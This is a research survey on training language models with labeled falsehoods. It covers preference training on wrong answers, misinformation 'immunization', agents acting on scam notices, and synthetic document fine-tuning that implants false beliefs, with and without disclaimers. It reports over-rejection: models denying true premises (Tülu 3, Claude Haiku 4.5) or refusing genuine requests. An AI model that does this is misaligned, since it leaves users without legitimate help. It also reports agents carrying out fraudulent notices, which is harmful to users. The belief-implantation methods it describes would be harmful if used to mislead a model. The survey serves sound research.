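As with penalties, measuring what the false answers add requires a comparison model trained on the true answers alone. Chen and colleagues come close to this comparison. Training on the best answers raised accuracy by 11 points, and DPO then added another 12. But the DPO stage used new prompts as well as worse answers, so the second gain may come partly from extra training.

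*PretrainRL* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) is a closer match. It studies questions about obscure facts, which models often answer with something better known, such as Rome when the correct capital is Florence. For each category of question, the researchers collected the 20 wrong answers the model gave most often, and paired each true answer with five of these chosen at random. They then trained base models, which had only been pretrained, with DPO, with the next-token loss on the true answers, or with both. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly on two sets of facts.

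| Model and facts | Before training | DPO alone | True answers alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, PopQA | 13.1 | 9.7 | 30.0 | 37.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, PopQA | 16.3 | 13.1 | 38.5 | 48.6 |
| Llama3-8B, PopQA | 23.7 | 15.7 | 13.4 | 50.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, Wikidata | 20.7 | 33.8 | 37.4 | 46.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, Wikidata | 24.0 | 38.5 | 31.5 | 47.6 |
| Llama3-8B, Wikidata | 27.6 | 54.4 | 53.2 | 64.7 |

Training on the comparison as well as the true answers helped in all six cases, by 8 to 16 points in five of them. The sixth gain, 37 points for Llama3-8B on PopQA, is probably misleading. Training on the true answers alone left that model worse than before, which suggests that this baseline run went wrong.

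On PopQA, DPO alone made every model less accurate, and likelihood displacement is a plausible reason. For Qwen3-4B, the share of questions with the correct answer among the model's top 50 candidates fell from 31.6 to 18.1 percent. In these cases, DPO made common wrong answers less likely without making the right one more likely.

Two features of the design limit what we can conclude from the gains. The test questions appear to be the same ones the models trained on, so the scores mostly measure how well false answers help a model memorize true ones. The DPO loss also contains the true answer, so adding it pushes the model harder toward the true answer as well as away from the false one. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) describes a cleaner test, which splits the DPO loss into a part that makes the preferred answer more likely and a part that makes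 the rejected answer less likely, then removes only the second part. However, that work used general instruction-following data and did not measure truthfulness.

Hamdan and Yuret's experiments on science questions suggest why training on true answers alone may not be enough. Training on correct answers made those answers more likely but barely reduced the probability of plausible wrong ones. Subtracting the scores of the copy trained on wrong answers from those of the copy trained on correct ones separated the two kinds of answer much more sharply. Subtracting them from the scores of a copy with no fine-tuning worked about as well. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) likewise found that, in reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, models trained only on their failures generalized best to new problems, although models trained on both successes and failures fit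 the training problems best.

Those models could already produce or recognize many of the right answers, but Liu and colleagues' models mostly could not. When asked what Yungay is the capital of, one model ranked the correct answer, Yungay Province, 29th among its candidates, with a probability of about 6 × 10⁻³³. Training the model to reject the 28 answers above it one by one would be a slow way to teach it the correct one.

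## Training models to reject and correct false claims

Preference pairs teach a model which of its own possible answers is better. But false claims also appear in users' questions and in messages that users ask the model to handle. Developers can prepare a model for this with ordinary fine-tuning, using the false claim as the input and a refusal or correction as the target answer.

Suppose a user writes that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, and the target reply is "Studies have not found that link". Developers usually apply the next-token loss only to the reply. The false claim is part of the input, but the model isn't trained to predict it, so training doesn't directly make the claim more probable, whereas training on a web page that contained the claim would. Training does make the reply more probable after that message and others like it.

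What the model learns depends on the target response. If every target is the same refusal, the model soon learns to complete it almost perfectly, and nearly all of the remaining loss comes from its first token. Training then mostly adjusts when the model refuses. A correction contains more information because it states the truth about the claim. Both kinds of target show the model how to respond to someone else's claim, which it can learn without changing what it would write if nobody had made the claim.

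### Knowing that a premise is false

Models often answer a question with a false premise even when they have the knowledge to reject it. In *Won't Get Fooled Again*, Hu, Luo and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3 whether tigers' eggs are bigger than chickens' eggs, and it replied that they are. When they asked whether tigers lay eggs, it correctly said no.

Twenty people wrote 2,365 questions with false premises and lightly edited each one to make a version with a true premise. The researchers used some of these pairs to train MACAW, a question-answering model with 11 billion parameters, to label each question as tricky or true before replying. After training on 256 pairs, it caught 81 percent of the false premises in new questions, up from 9 percent. Those pairs were too few to have taught it the facts behind hundreds of unrelated test questions, so they must mostly have taught it to use facts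 it already had.

Knowing more about a subject doesn't guarantee that a model will reject false claims about it. The Lancet's *Large language models and misinformation* reports that Mahmud Omar and colleagues tested 20 models on 3.4 million prompts containing fabricated medical information, and that the models fine-tuned for medicine did consistently worse than the general ones. The models also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of medical training.

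Judging a fact and stating it are also partly separate abilities. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight open models on 150 invented facts, such as a made-up cure for a made-up disease. The training text only stated the facts, each in ten wordings. The models learned to judge whether a proposed answer was right before they could state the answer, and later training on unrelated facts damaged their ability to state the facts more than their ability to judge them. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar gap between judging and stating old stock prices and basketball scores.

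The researchers then rewrote the training text to give each fact a new answer, without marking the old one as false. The models gave the new answer when asked an open question. But when asked whether each answer was correct, they said yes to the new one and still said yes to the old one.

A model trained only on the truth may state it correctly and still agree with a user who asserts the falsehood. This is a good argument for training on rejections, but Davidson and colleagues did not test whether labeled rejections solve the problem.

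### The vaccine analogy

The idea of training on small amounts of labeled misinformation comes partly from psychology. In 1961, William McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis published experiments on whether people resist persuasion better after seeing weak arguments against their beliefs, together with refutations. They compared this to vaccination, and the approach became known as inoculation theory.

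A psychological inoculation combines a warning that someone may try to mislead you with a weakened example of the misleading argument and a refutation of it. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022), in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, put both parts into 90-second videos about manipulation techniques such as scapegoating and false dilemmas. In five laboratory studies, the videos improved people's ability to recognize the techniques by 0.28 to 0.68 standard deviations. They had a smaller effect on what people said they would share, at 0.10 to 0.22 standard deviations. In a field test on YouTube, recognition improved by slightly less than the minimum the researchers had decided in advance would be of interest.

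These studies mostly asked people directly about manipulation. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) point out in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* that it is unclear whether people also spot manipulation techniques without being asked to look for them.

Sander van der Linden, one of the researchers behind the videos, and Yara Kyrychenko argued in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2026 that language models need immunization too. The analogy is loose. A person who watches a video gets an explanation and can decide to be more careful, while fine-tuning adjusts a model's parameters until certain replies become more probable. Whether this produces anything like resistance is an empirical question. (Inoculation prompting, which uses instructions that ask for unwanted answers during training, is a different method despite its name.)

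### Immunizing models with fact-checked claims

Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025), in *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*, tested the idea with 1,611 claims about politics, health and science that fact-checkers had found to be false. Each came with a correction based on the fact-checker's work. The researchers mixed the claims with 30,609 question-answer pairs from SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages, so that false claims made up 5 percent of the items. They fine-tuned four open chat models on the mixture and tested them on TruthfulQA and 200 held-out false claims.

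| Model | TruthfulQA, before | TruthfulQA, after | False claims rejected, before | False claims rejected, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 38.2% | 47.6% | 41.5% | 68.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | 35.1% | 48.3% | 43.0% | 74.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.3% | 55.8% | 47.5% | 79.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 44.7% | 58.2% | 51.0% | 82.5% |
| Average | 40.1% | 52.5% | 45.8% | 76.0% |

TruthfulQA accuracy rose by 12.4 points on average and the rejection rate by 30.2 points. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice knowledge test, fell by only half a point. With 200 test claims, the rejection rates have a margin of error of about 6 or 7 points, so sampling error can't explain their increase.

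Raza and colleagues describe supervised fine-tuning on corrections as "direct negative supervision" and say that the training objective penalizes a model for endorsing a false claim. But the objective has no term that directly penalizes endorsements, as the unlikelihood loss does. Training makes an endorsement less probable only by making the correction more probable.

More broadly, the researchers hope that models will learn the patterns of misinformation and not just a list of claims. These patterns include invented citations, questions with a false premise and vague phrases such as "some experts believe". To test this, they trained a model on false health claims alone. It then rejected 84.2 percent of held-out health claims, 68.5 percent of false science claims and 61.8 percent of false political claims.

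The paper doesn't report rejection rates for each subject before this training. If they were all close to the 46 percent average in the main experiment, the training raised rejection by about 38 points on health and 19 points on the other two subjects, so about half of the gain carried over. The model had therefore learned more than the individual health claims. It may have learned to recognize misinformation, or it may have learned to reject claims in general, which would also raise rejection on new subjects.

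The researchers also varied the share of false claims in the mixture, which they call the dose, using Mistral-7B:

| Dose of false claims | TruthfulQA | False claims rejected | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (no fine-tuning) | 42.3% | 47.5% | 58.4% |
| 2% | 47.8% | 64.5% | 58.2% |
| 5% | 55.8% | 79.0% | 57.9% |
| 10% | 57.2% | 83.5% | 57.1% |
| 20% | 56.8% | 85.0% | 55.2% |

Most of the improvement had appeared by a dose of 5 percent. At 20 percent, TruthfulQA scores had stopped improving and MMLU scores were 3.2 points below their starting level. Raza and colleagues therefore recommend a dose of 5 to 10 percent.

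The recommendation is less precise than it looks because it is stated as a share of training tokens, while the 1,611 claims in the main experiment are 5 percent of the items. Their share of tokens could be quite different. It is also unclear how the higher doses were reached. With 1,611 claims, a 20 percent dose requires either repeating claims or dropping about four fifths of the question-answer pairs. Either change could affect MMLU scores for reasons unrelated to the falsehoods.

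### What the immunization results leave open

The 0 percent row in the dose table is the original model without fine-tuning. Raza and colleagues did not train a model on the 30,609 true SQuAD question-answer pairs alone, so the comparison combines the effect of those pairs with the effect of the false claims. SQuAD answers are short phrases copied from a passage, and training on them could make a chat model's answers to TruthfulQA better or worse.

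The rest of the table reduces this concern. The models with doses of 2 and 5 percent both trained on true pairs as well as false claims, but the 5 percent model scored 8 points higher on TruthfulQA, and its rejection rate for false claims was 14.5 points higher. The extra false claims therefore probably account for more than half of the 5 percent model's 13.5-point gain on TruthfulQA and almost half of its 31.5-point gain in rejection.

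Overlap with TruthfulQA is another possible explanation, because Raza and colleagues report no check for shared content. They also give a single accuracy figure and no separate score for informativeness.

Most seriously, Raza and colleagues do not report how often the models accept true claims. Every claim presented on its own in the training data was false, while the true material consisted of questions about passages. A model could therefore lower its loss by rejecting anything that looked like a claim. Raza and colleagues acknowledge that an immunized model might refuse legitimate questions about vaccines, but did not measure this.

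A small change in the acceptance of true claims could matter a great deal. Davidson and colleagues score a model's judgment in a way that takes account of how common falsehoods are:

score = (1 − α) × (share of true claims accepted) + α × (share of false claims rejected) − max(α, 1 − α)

Here α is the share of claims that are false, and the last term is the accuracy a model would get by always giving the more common verdict. Suppose one in ten of the claims users ask about is false (α = 0.1). The average increase in rejection of false claims, from 45.8 to 76.0 percent, would add 0.1 × 30.2 = 3.0 points to the score. A 3.4-point fall in acceptance of true claims would cancel that gain, because it would subtract 0.9 × 3.4 = 3.1 points. If half of the claims were false, acceptance of true claims would have to fall by about 30 points to cancel the gain.

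### Models that reject true claims

This kind of failure has occurred in a released model. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied Tülu 3, an open model whose developers published its fine-tuning data. The data's roughly 940,000 examples included about 250 questions such as "When did James Watt invent the airplane?", each with a reply denying the premise. Tülu 3 learned to deny true premises in questions of the same format. When asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it replied that he had not invented it.

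To confirm the cause, the researchers varied the number of these denials in the training data and the number of correctly answered questions about real inventions. Models trained on fewer denials or more correctly answered questions rejected fewer true facts, and all the models still rejected more than 90 percent of the false ones.

Putting other text before the question also helped, even when that text was further denials. Murray and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to deny short, standalone questions like those in its training data.

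They found similar behavior in Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", it replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. It rejected "Is 2+5=7?" in all 20 attempts, but never rejected "Is it true that 2+5=7?". Its training data is not public, so the cause is uncertain. But the model gives the right sum even while rejecting it, so it has retained the knowledge, and something in the wording triggers the rejection.

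The experiment by Hu and colleagues suggests that developers need to include ordinary questions among their true examples, as well as true counterparts to the false premises. Their training data paired every false premise with a true one, yet MACAW began to label ordinary science questions as tricky. They then mixed some ordinary questions into the training. F1 in this table measures how closely the model's answers to ordinary questions match the words of the reference answers.

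| Training | False premises caught | Ordinary questions labeled tricky | F1 on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.7% | 0.0% | 55.0 |
| 256 pairs | 81.3% | 23.9% | 23.9 |
| 256 pairs and ordinary questions | 72.1% | 1.8% | 30.4 |
| 1,187 pairs | 88.8% | 12.6% | 32.3 |
| 1,187 pairs and ordinary questions | 85.6% | 1.4% | 49.1 |

Training on closely matched true questions was not enough to prevent false alarms on other kinds of questions. Adding ordinary questions nearly eliminated these false alarms but lowered the share of false premises caught by 3 to 9 points. Even in the best case, answers to ordinary questions were still worse than before training.

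### Better rejection without better answers

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *When helpfulness backfires*, show how much a model's rejection of false claims can improve while its other answers stay the same. They asked models to write about differences between two drugs that are really one drug under two names, such as why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini complied with all 50 requests, even though earlier tests had shown they could match the names almost perfectly.

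The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o mini and Llama-3-8B to reject 300 such requests. They then tested both models on cancer drugs that were not in the training data.

| | GPT-4o mini | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| False-premise requests rejected, before | 12% | 30% |
| False-premise requests rejected, after | 100% | 99% |
| Rejected for the correct reason, after | 79% | 70% |
| Valid requests carried out, after | 15 of 20 | 12 of 20 |

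The models also learned to reject similar requests about singers, writers and places, so the training taught them something more general than a list of drug names. They became much better at rejecting this kind of request, but their scores on TruthfulQA and nine other benchmarks barely changed, so they were not measurably more truthful elsewhere.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the training did not cause over-rejection, because the models mostly complied with valid requests and explained their refusals. That is a generous reading of the last row. The sample is small, but a model that rejects a quarter or more of valid requests would frustrate its users.

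Differences in the training targets probably explain the contrast with the 12-point gain on TruthfulQA in the immunization experiment. Fact-checkers' corrections contain facts on many subjects, some of which TruthfulQA tests, while the drug rejections all make the same point, that two names refer to the same thing. A developer who wants better answers as well as more rejections should therefore probably train on corrections. However, corrections may contain details the model doesn't know, and training on such details made models less truthful in the *FLAME* biography experiments.

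### Acting on notices the model distrusts

A model can judge a claim to be false and still act on it. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave five models simulated tools for submitting forms, making payments, sending messages and adding calendar events. They wrote 196 false notices, such as one asking bank customers to unlock an account by entering a one-time code, and paired each with a genuine notice from the same fictional organization.

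Each model first rated a notice's credibility from 1 to 7. A user then asked it to do what the notice called for. The researchers counted an action as harmful if the model made a complete tool call with the harmful content. They repeated the test with a short warning beforehand that messages about urgent deadlines, account verification or fees are often fraudulent.

| Model | Acted on false notices it had rated 3 or lower | Harmful actions: no warning → warning | Legitimate actions: no warning → warning |
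|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63% | 75% → 53% | 96% → 78% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 73% | 83% → 79% | 99% → 97% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 99% → 97% | 100% → 100% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 67% | 72% → 52% | 99% → 92% |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 27% | 29% → 7% | 89% → 48% |

Even the most cautious model, Google's Gemini-3.6-Flash, acted on 27 percent of the notices it had rated untrustworthy. Qwen3-14B acted on nearly all of those it had rated untrustworthy.

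Part of this gap exists because the models obey the user. In another test, the user forwarded the details of a notice and asked the model to handle it however it thought best. On average across the five models, harmful actions on distrusted notices fell from 67 to 27 percent. Legitimate actions fell by a similar proportion, so the models had become more passive in general.

The models also could not check many of the notices. Of the 196 notices, 117 concerned logistics, such as a changed location or deadline, and a model cannot know whether a fictional university has closed. Gemini refused every false request for credentials or payment but carried out 48 percent of the false logistics requests, even though it rated those notices 1.7 out of 7 on average. The kind of action requested seems to have influenced Gemini more than the notice's credibility did.

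An experiment with more obvious scams supports the same conclusion. The researchers added spelling mistakes, generic greetings and excessive capital letters to the notices without changing the requested actions. Credibility ratings fell by almost one point, but the rate of harmful actions fell by only 5 percentage points. Training that only lowers a model's credibility ratings for false notices may therefore do little to change how it acts.

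Merely asking the models for a rating made them safer. Without that request, the rate of harmful actions rose by 15 percentage points on average, and Gemini's rose from 29 to 48 percent. An evaluation that asks a model to judge a claim before acting on it may make the model look more careful than it would be in ordinary use.

### Warnings and weakened examples

The forewarning prevented about as many harmful actions in Gemini as in Gemma-2-27B, but it blocked many more legitimate ones in Gemini. For Gemini, it prevented 22 harmful actions per hundred false notices and blocked 41 legitimate actions per hundred genuine notices. For Gemma-2-27B, the corresponding figures were 20 and 7. A bank might accept Gemini's trade-off for large payments, but most people would not want an assistant that ignores half of their genuine mail.

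Kanaan and colleagues also tested full inoculation messages, which added examples of false notices and refutations to the warning. These worked no better than the warning alone in any of the five models. They did help the models rate false notices lower than genuine ones, but that improvement didn't fully carry over to the models' actions. Qwen3-14B's ratings improved, but its behavior barely changed.

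An earlier test on 20 hand-written notices gave more mixed results. Adding one worked example of a manipulative notice to the warning lowered Gemma-2-27B's rate of harmful actions from 44 percent to 23 percent, but raised Llama-3.1-8B's rate from 20 percent to 32 percent. The weakened dose of manipulation, the distinctive part of psychological inoculation, therefore has no consistent benefit in a model's prompt.

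### Training a model not to act

Fine-tuning had a larger effect than any of these messages. Kanaan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B to respond to 249 false notices with a refusal and to 249 genuine ones with the correct action. They also trained control models on the same number of items, all genuine. The immunization experiment had no such control.

The test used 204 real attacks (false claims from fact-checking archives and scam text messages) and 203 genuine requests. The results for the trained models are averages over three training runs.

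| Model and test | Harmful: untrained | Harmful: trained on genuine notices only | Harmful: trained on false and genuine notices | Legitimate: trained on false and genuine notices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, rating first | 77.5% | 97.2% | 27.3% | 96.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no rating | 92.2% | 97.9% | 70.9% | 99.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B, rating first | 86.8% | 98.7% | 15.5% | 83.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B, no rating | 93.6% | 98.7% | 43.8% | 99.0% |

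The untrained models carried out 97.5 percent of the genuine requests, and the controls carried out more than 99 percent. With the rating question, Llama stayed almost as useful, and its rate of harmful actions fell by about 50 percentage points. Gemma became even safer but refused about one in six genuine requests.

The control, training on genuine notices alone, made both models more willing to act on anything, including attacks. The false notices therefore reduced Llama's harmful actions by 70 points compared with the control, but by 50 compared with the model before this training. The immunization experiment could overstate or understate its effect for a similar reason, since nobody knows how training on SQuAD alone would have changed those models.

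Much of the protection disappeared when the test left out the rating question. Llama still acted on 71 percent of the attacks, and its results varied so much between training runs that the reduction could be due to chance. Although the training had included no ratings, the models had apparently learned to refuse much more often once credibility had come up in the conversation.

It is also unclear whether the models learned to refuse false notices or just urgent ones. In the training pair that Kanaan and colleagues print, the false notice announces that a university has closed and threatens to cancel students' financial aid unless they reapply by 5 p.m., while the genuine notice invites students to register for a volunteer fair. A model can tell these apart by urgency alone. Every refusal also had the same wording, so the training targets didn't show why a particular notice was false. A fair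 test of whether the models can tell true notices from false ones would include genuine notices with urgent deadlines.

Even so, this is some of the strongest evidence that labeled falsehoods can change what a model does. The models were trained on generated notices and tested on real attacks, so they had not memorized the attacks. The training and the test used the same four tools, so there is no evidence that the models learned to use unfamiliar tools safely. Kanaan and colleagues also did not measure whether the models became more truthful when answering questions.

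Combining methods can make models too cautious. When the researchers also gave the fine-tuned models an inoculation message, harmful actions fell to 13 percent for Llama and 7 percent for Gemma. But Llama then carried out only 76 percent of the genuine requests and Gemma only 72 percent, and the researchers advise against the combination.

### Practice in checking a model's own answers

Training a model to detect misinformation gives it practice judging other people's claims. This could help it avoid the same mistakes in its own writing, but the evidence so far gives little reason to expect that to happen automatically. For example, the drug-name training barely affected models' scores on other benchmarks.

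Training works better when the model has to check answers it has written. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) combined this practice with training on solving math problems. It reports that the average score of a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters rose from 20.2 to 22.7 percent across six benchmarks, a better result than training on solutions alone. The gain is modest, and a calculation step is easier to check than a remembered fact because the model can redo the calculation.

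*Do I Really Know?* (2026) applies the idea to factual questions. The model trains on written-out checks of its own answers and learns to give fewer wrong answers while still answering most questions, rather than just saying "I don't know" more often. The improvement also carried over to question sets not used for training.

Such training text can contain both the model's original mistake and the check. The method therefore masks the false parts, leaving them out of the loss. If a draft answer links knuckle cracking to arthritis, the model can use that draft as context for the check without being trained to write it.

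## Warnings written into the training text

Unlike masking, which keeps a false sentence out of the next-token loss, a disclaimer at the top of a page leaves every sentence below it in the loss, so the model is still trained to write the falsehoods. The hope is that it learns to write them only after a disclaimer.

### The loss on a page with a warning

Write d for the disclaimer and c for the false claim that follows it. The next-token loss on the page is

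L = −log p(d) − log p(c | d),

where p(c | d) is the probability that the model gives to the claim after the disclaimer. Training lowers L by raising both probabilities. But a user's question q usually comes without a disclaimer, so truthfulness depends on p(c | q). That quantity appears nowhere in L, so no term pushes it down. An unlikelihood loss would add such a term, −log(1 − p(c | q)).

Take a page with two sentences: "This page is false. Cracking your knuckles causes arthritis." Training on it includes these steps:

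| Text so far | Next word | What becomes more probable |
|---|---|---|
| This page is | false | "false" as a description of the page |
| This page is false. | Cracking | A sentence about knuckles after a warning |
| This page is false. Cracking your knuckles causes | arthritis | "arthritis" after a warning and the words about knuckles |

The word "false" comes before the claim, so the model never has to read the claim and predict a verdict on it.

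How far the last change carries over to text without a warning depends on which parameters absorb it. Suppose a tiny model has only two parameters, a and b, and gives "arthritis" a probability of

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a + bw))),

where w is 1 if the page has a warning and 0 if it doesn't. The model starts with a = −2.2 and b = 0, so p is 10 percent in both cases. If every training page has a warning, each step raises a and b by the same amount. By the time p reaches 90 percent on those pages, a has risen to 0, and the probability without a warning is 50 percent.

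| Training pages | a | b | p with a warning | p without a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2.2 | 0 | 10% | 10% |
| The claim, always with a warning | 0 | 2.2 | 90% | 50% |
| The same, plus enough unmarked pages that deny the claim | −2.2 | 4.4 | 90% | 10% |

In the last row, the unmarked pages keep *a* low, so *b* must account for the whole difference. The warning works as intended here only because the model has also seen truthful text about the subject without a warning.

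A real network can divide the change in other proportions. Sutradhar and Roger tested something similar in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about false facts, each preceded by a tag that stated the fact. They tried three learning rates, which set the size of each training step. At all three, the model soon accepted a fact when the tag was present. At the lowest rate, training left its belief without the tag unchanged. At two and four times that rate, the model also came to believe the facts without the tag. So a model can learn to believe a falsehood only when a marker is present, but the loss formula doesn't guarantee it. Those tags also endorsed the facts, which makes them an easier cue to learn from than a warning that contradicts the text below it.

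### Implanting a false belief

To test whether a warning stops a model from believing a falsehood, researchers need a reliable way to make the model believe it when there is no warning. They usually use synthetic document fine-tuning, which safety researchers developed for other purposes, such as testing how a model behaves when it is wrong about its situation. The most thorough study of the method is *Believe It or Not*, in which Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false facts, usually one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta.

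For each claim, the researchers started with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim is true, including background and consequences. A language model then proposed document types, such as news articles and textbooks, came up with ideas for each type, wrote the documents and revised them once. This produced 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, or 20 million tokens per claim, for roughly $80. The researchers mixed these documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained the model on everything with the next-token loss.

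They sorted the facts into four grades of plausibility. The cutoff here is the date at which the model's original training data ends.

| Grade | Number of facts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane |
| Event before the cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections in August 2022 |
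| Event after the cutoff | 5 | An uprising against Syria's Assad regime failed in December 2024 |

The grades are rough, since the egregious facts range from baking cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F to 2 + 2 having different answers in different places. The events after the cutoff are the weakest test, because the model had no contrary information and often favored the false version before any training. One event on the published list, an attack on Minnesota lawmakers in June 2025, really happened, though its inclusion may be a mistake.

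For comparison, the researchers also tried two methods that need less compute. For the first, they generated 20 persuasive system prompts (standing instructions placed before the conversation) for each fact and used the best one. The second was AlphaEdit, which directly rewrites the parameters linking a subject to a fact about it.

### How deep the belief goes

Slocum and colleagues tested whether models would apply the false fact in tasks where it was relevant but not mentioned. A model trained on the cake claim had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Another model judged whether each answer fit the false account or the true one. Document training and prompting both led models to use the false fact, except on practical tasks involving egregious facts. AlphaEdit mostly failed to do so. Training on paraphrases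 of the original description worked about as well as training on varied documents for direct questions, but much less well for these indirect ones.

Outside users have had more trouble getting models to apply implanted facts across contexts. In *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, Højmark and Scheurer (2026) report that at Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behavior, models often recalled an implanted fact when asked directly but didn't use it in a task. Part of the fix was to remove a short tag that Slocum and colleagues had put at the start of every generated document and left out of the loss. The tag had kept models from bringing up the fact in unrelated conversations. A repeated string at the top of a document can therefore affect when a model brings up a claim, even if the model still believes the claim when asked.

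In the robustness tests, researchers told models that they had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense. They also asked the models to find the errors in a text that assumed the false claim, and had a second model argue against the claim over four turns. Prompted models often gave up the claim, while models trained on documents mostly kept it, except for some egregious falsehoods. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to critique a text.

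Longer reasoning did not help either. Qwen3-32B, which can reason at length before answering, believed six implanted false claims about as firmly however much it reasoned, up to about 1,200 tokens, and it changed its position partway through in at most 10 percent of cases. Belief fell substantially when a simulated web search returned the true account. But a model without the implanted claims was swayed about as easily when the same search returned the false account, so the drop may only mean that models accept whatever a search returns.

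In the third set of tests, Slocum and colleagues trained a probe on 200 true and false statements of general knowledge, then applied it to the implanted facts. They counted a belief as implanted when the probe classified the false statement as true and the true one as false. Document training passed this test for most facts not graded egregious. But prompting passed too, even though prompted models abandoned their facts under pressure, so this probe alone is weak evidence of a lasting belief.

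A stricter probe looked for any direction in the activations that separates implanted falsehoods from truths. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in one copy of the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and the probe's data also included 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained the probe on 59 of these 60 subjects and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each subject. It detected most of the false facts but missed all the events after the cutoff and three of the five before it. Detecting a false fact doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it, because the generated documents used words such as "surprising" far more often than ordinary web pages do. Features that respond to normality and features that respond to hypothetical scenarios both contributed to the probe's classifications.

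None of these tests can settle whether a model really believes something. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that a model with an implanted fact may still be playing a role, or may treat the fact as true only in some contexts. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* calls measurement the core problem, because language models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than well-defined beliefs. Judging a warning, though, only requires knowing whether the false claim appears in ordinary answers, which the behavioral tests measure well.

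### Adding disclaimers to the documents

Slocum and colleagues then repeated the training with a warning at the top of every generated document. They tried several versions:

- A single sentence identified the text as a synthetic document, inserted into training data to make language models believe something false.
- A longer preamble added a summary of the false account and pointed out which parts of it were false.
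- A more conspicuous line called the text a "fake document from Makebelievistan".

All the warnings weakened belief in the egregious facts. For the other grades, they made little or no difference, and the longer or more conspicuous warnings did no better than the plain sentence.

When the researchers showed the models a document marked with a warning and asked whether it was trustworthy, the models easily identified it as false. Llama rated even the unmarked documents on most subjects as looking highly machine-generated, often almost as much so as the marked ones. Implanting a fact through synthetic document fine-tuning worked just as well after the researchers had trained the model on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post about the technique.

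Hu and colleagues found a similar gap with false premises, such as tigers laying eggs. *Shared Imagination* (2024) reports the same gap for invented concepts. When asked directly, models often recognized that the concepts were invented, but they seldom rejected them when answering questions about them.

### Warnings with an instruction to pretend

The exception was an instruction to pretend. The researchers trained the model on generated conversations in which a system prompt gave the false account, stated that it was false and told the model to act as if it were true. When they removed the prompt for testing, the model no longer showed the implanted belief for facts of any grade.

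This version changed both the format and the instruction, so the researchers tested them separately.

| | Generated documents | Generated conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Warning only | Less belief in egregious facts, little or no effect on others | Less belief in egregious facts, no effect on others |
| Warning and instruction to pretend | No belief in egregious facts, partial effect on others | No implanted belief in any grade |

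The partial effect in the lower left was clearest on the hardest test, which presents both accounts in full and asks the model which is more likely to be true. Conversations alone don't explain the result, because conversations without a warning implanted facts as well as documents did when the loss covered both speakers. They implanted facts less well when the loss covered only the assistant's replies.

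Slocum and colleagues suggest that the instruction directs the training changes to a part of the model that handles role-play and leaves its usual truthful character unchanged, but they did not measure where the changes occurred. Alternatively, the prompt may have already made the false answers easy to predict, leaving little to learn. However, the long preamble also summarized the false account and did not have this effect.

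### Credible sources and consistent stories

The apparent quality of a source is a weaker kind of label. Slocum and colleagues made four versions of their finished documents, changing as little else as possible. One version replaced the invented people and institutions with famous real ones, another used believable fictional ones, and a third removed names and affiliations. None of these three changes affected belief.

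The fourth version replaced technical language with everyday words, and belief fell on some tests, especially the one that compares full accounts. But the change often made the documents more generic, and the accounts in that test were highly technical, so a loss of authority may not explain the drop. In a separate experiment that began with rough drafts, making the documents more direct and more consistent with one another increased belief considerably, while making them more realistic had much less effect.

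None of these versions used a source with a bad reputation, such as a satirical website or a known fraudster. Every source also asserted the same falsehood, so the model couldn't learn from the documents which sources were accurate. Tags might therefore have more effect if some marked true statements and others marked false ones.

### Why the warnings had so little effect

Slocum and colleagues offer two possible explanations for why the warnings failed. During training, the model may not use its ability to recognize false documents, or it may recognize them and absorb their content anyway. The second is unsurprising given the loss argument, because recognizing that a page is false doesn't reduce the claim's probability unless the training data teaches the model to behave differently when the warning is absent.

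The design provided almost no such reason. Every document about the fact had a warning and then asserted the fact. No documents argued against it, and a random sample of web pages would rarely have mentioned it. This is the second row of the toy example, where the claim leaks into text without a warning. The same disclaimers might have worked much better if the mixture had included unmarked pages on the true Kansas vote. Some of the evidence on unlabeled misconceptions supports this, since Jia and colleagues found that models' support for medical claims followed the share of documents on each side.

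The model's existing knowledge can partly take the place of such pages. The probability that the model gave to the false version beforehand predicted how well the implant would work, accounting for around 60 percent of the variation on most tests. Llama's original training text included a great deal about gravity, which may be why a warning helped with egregious facts.

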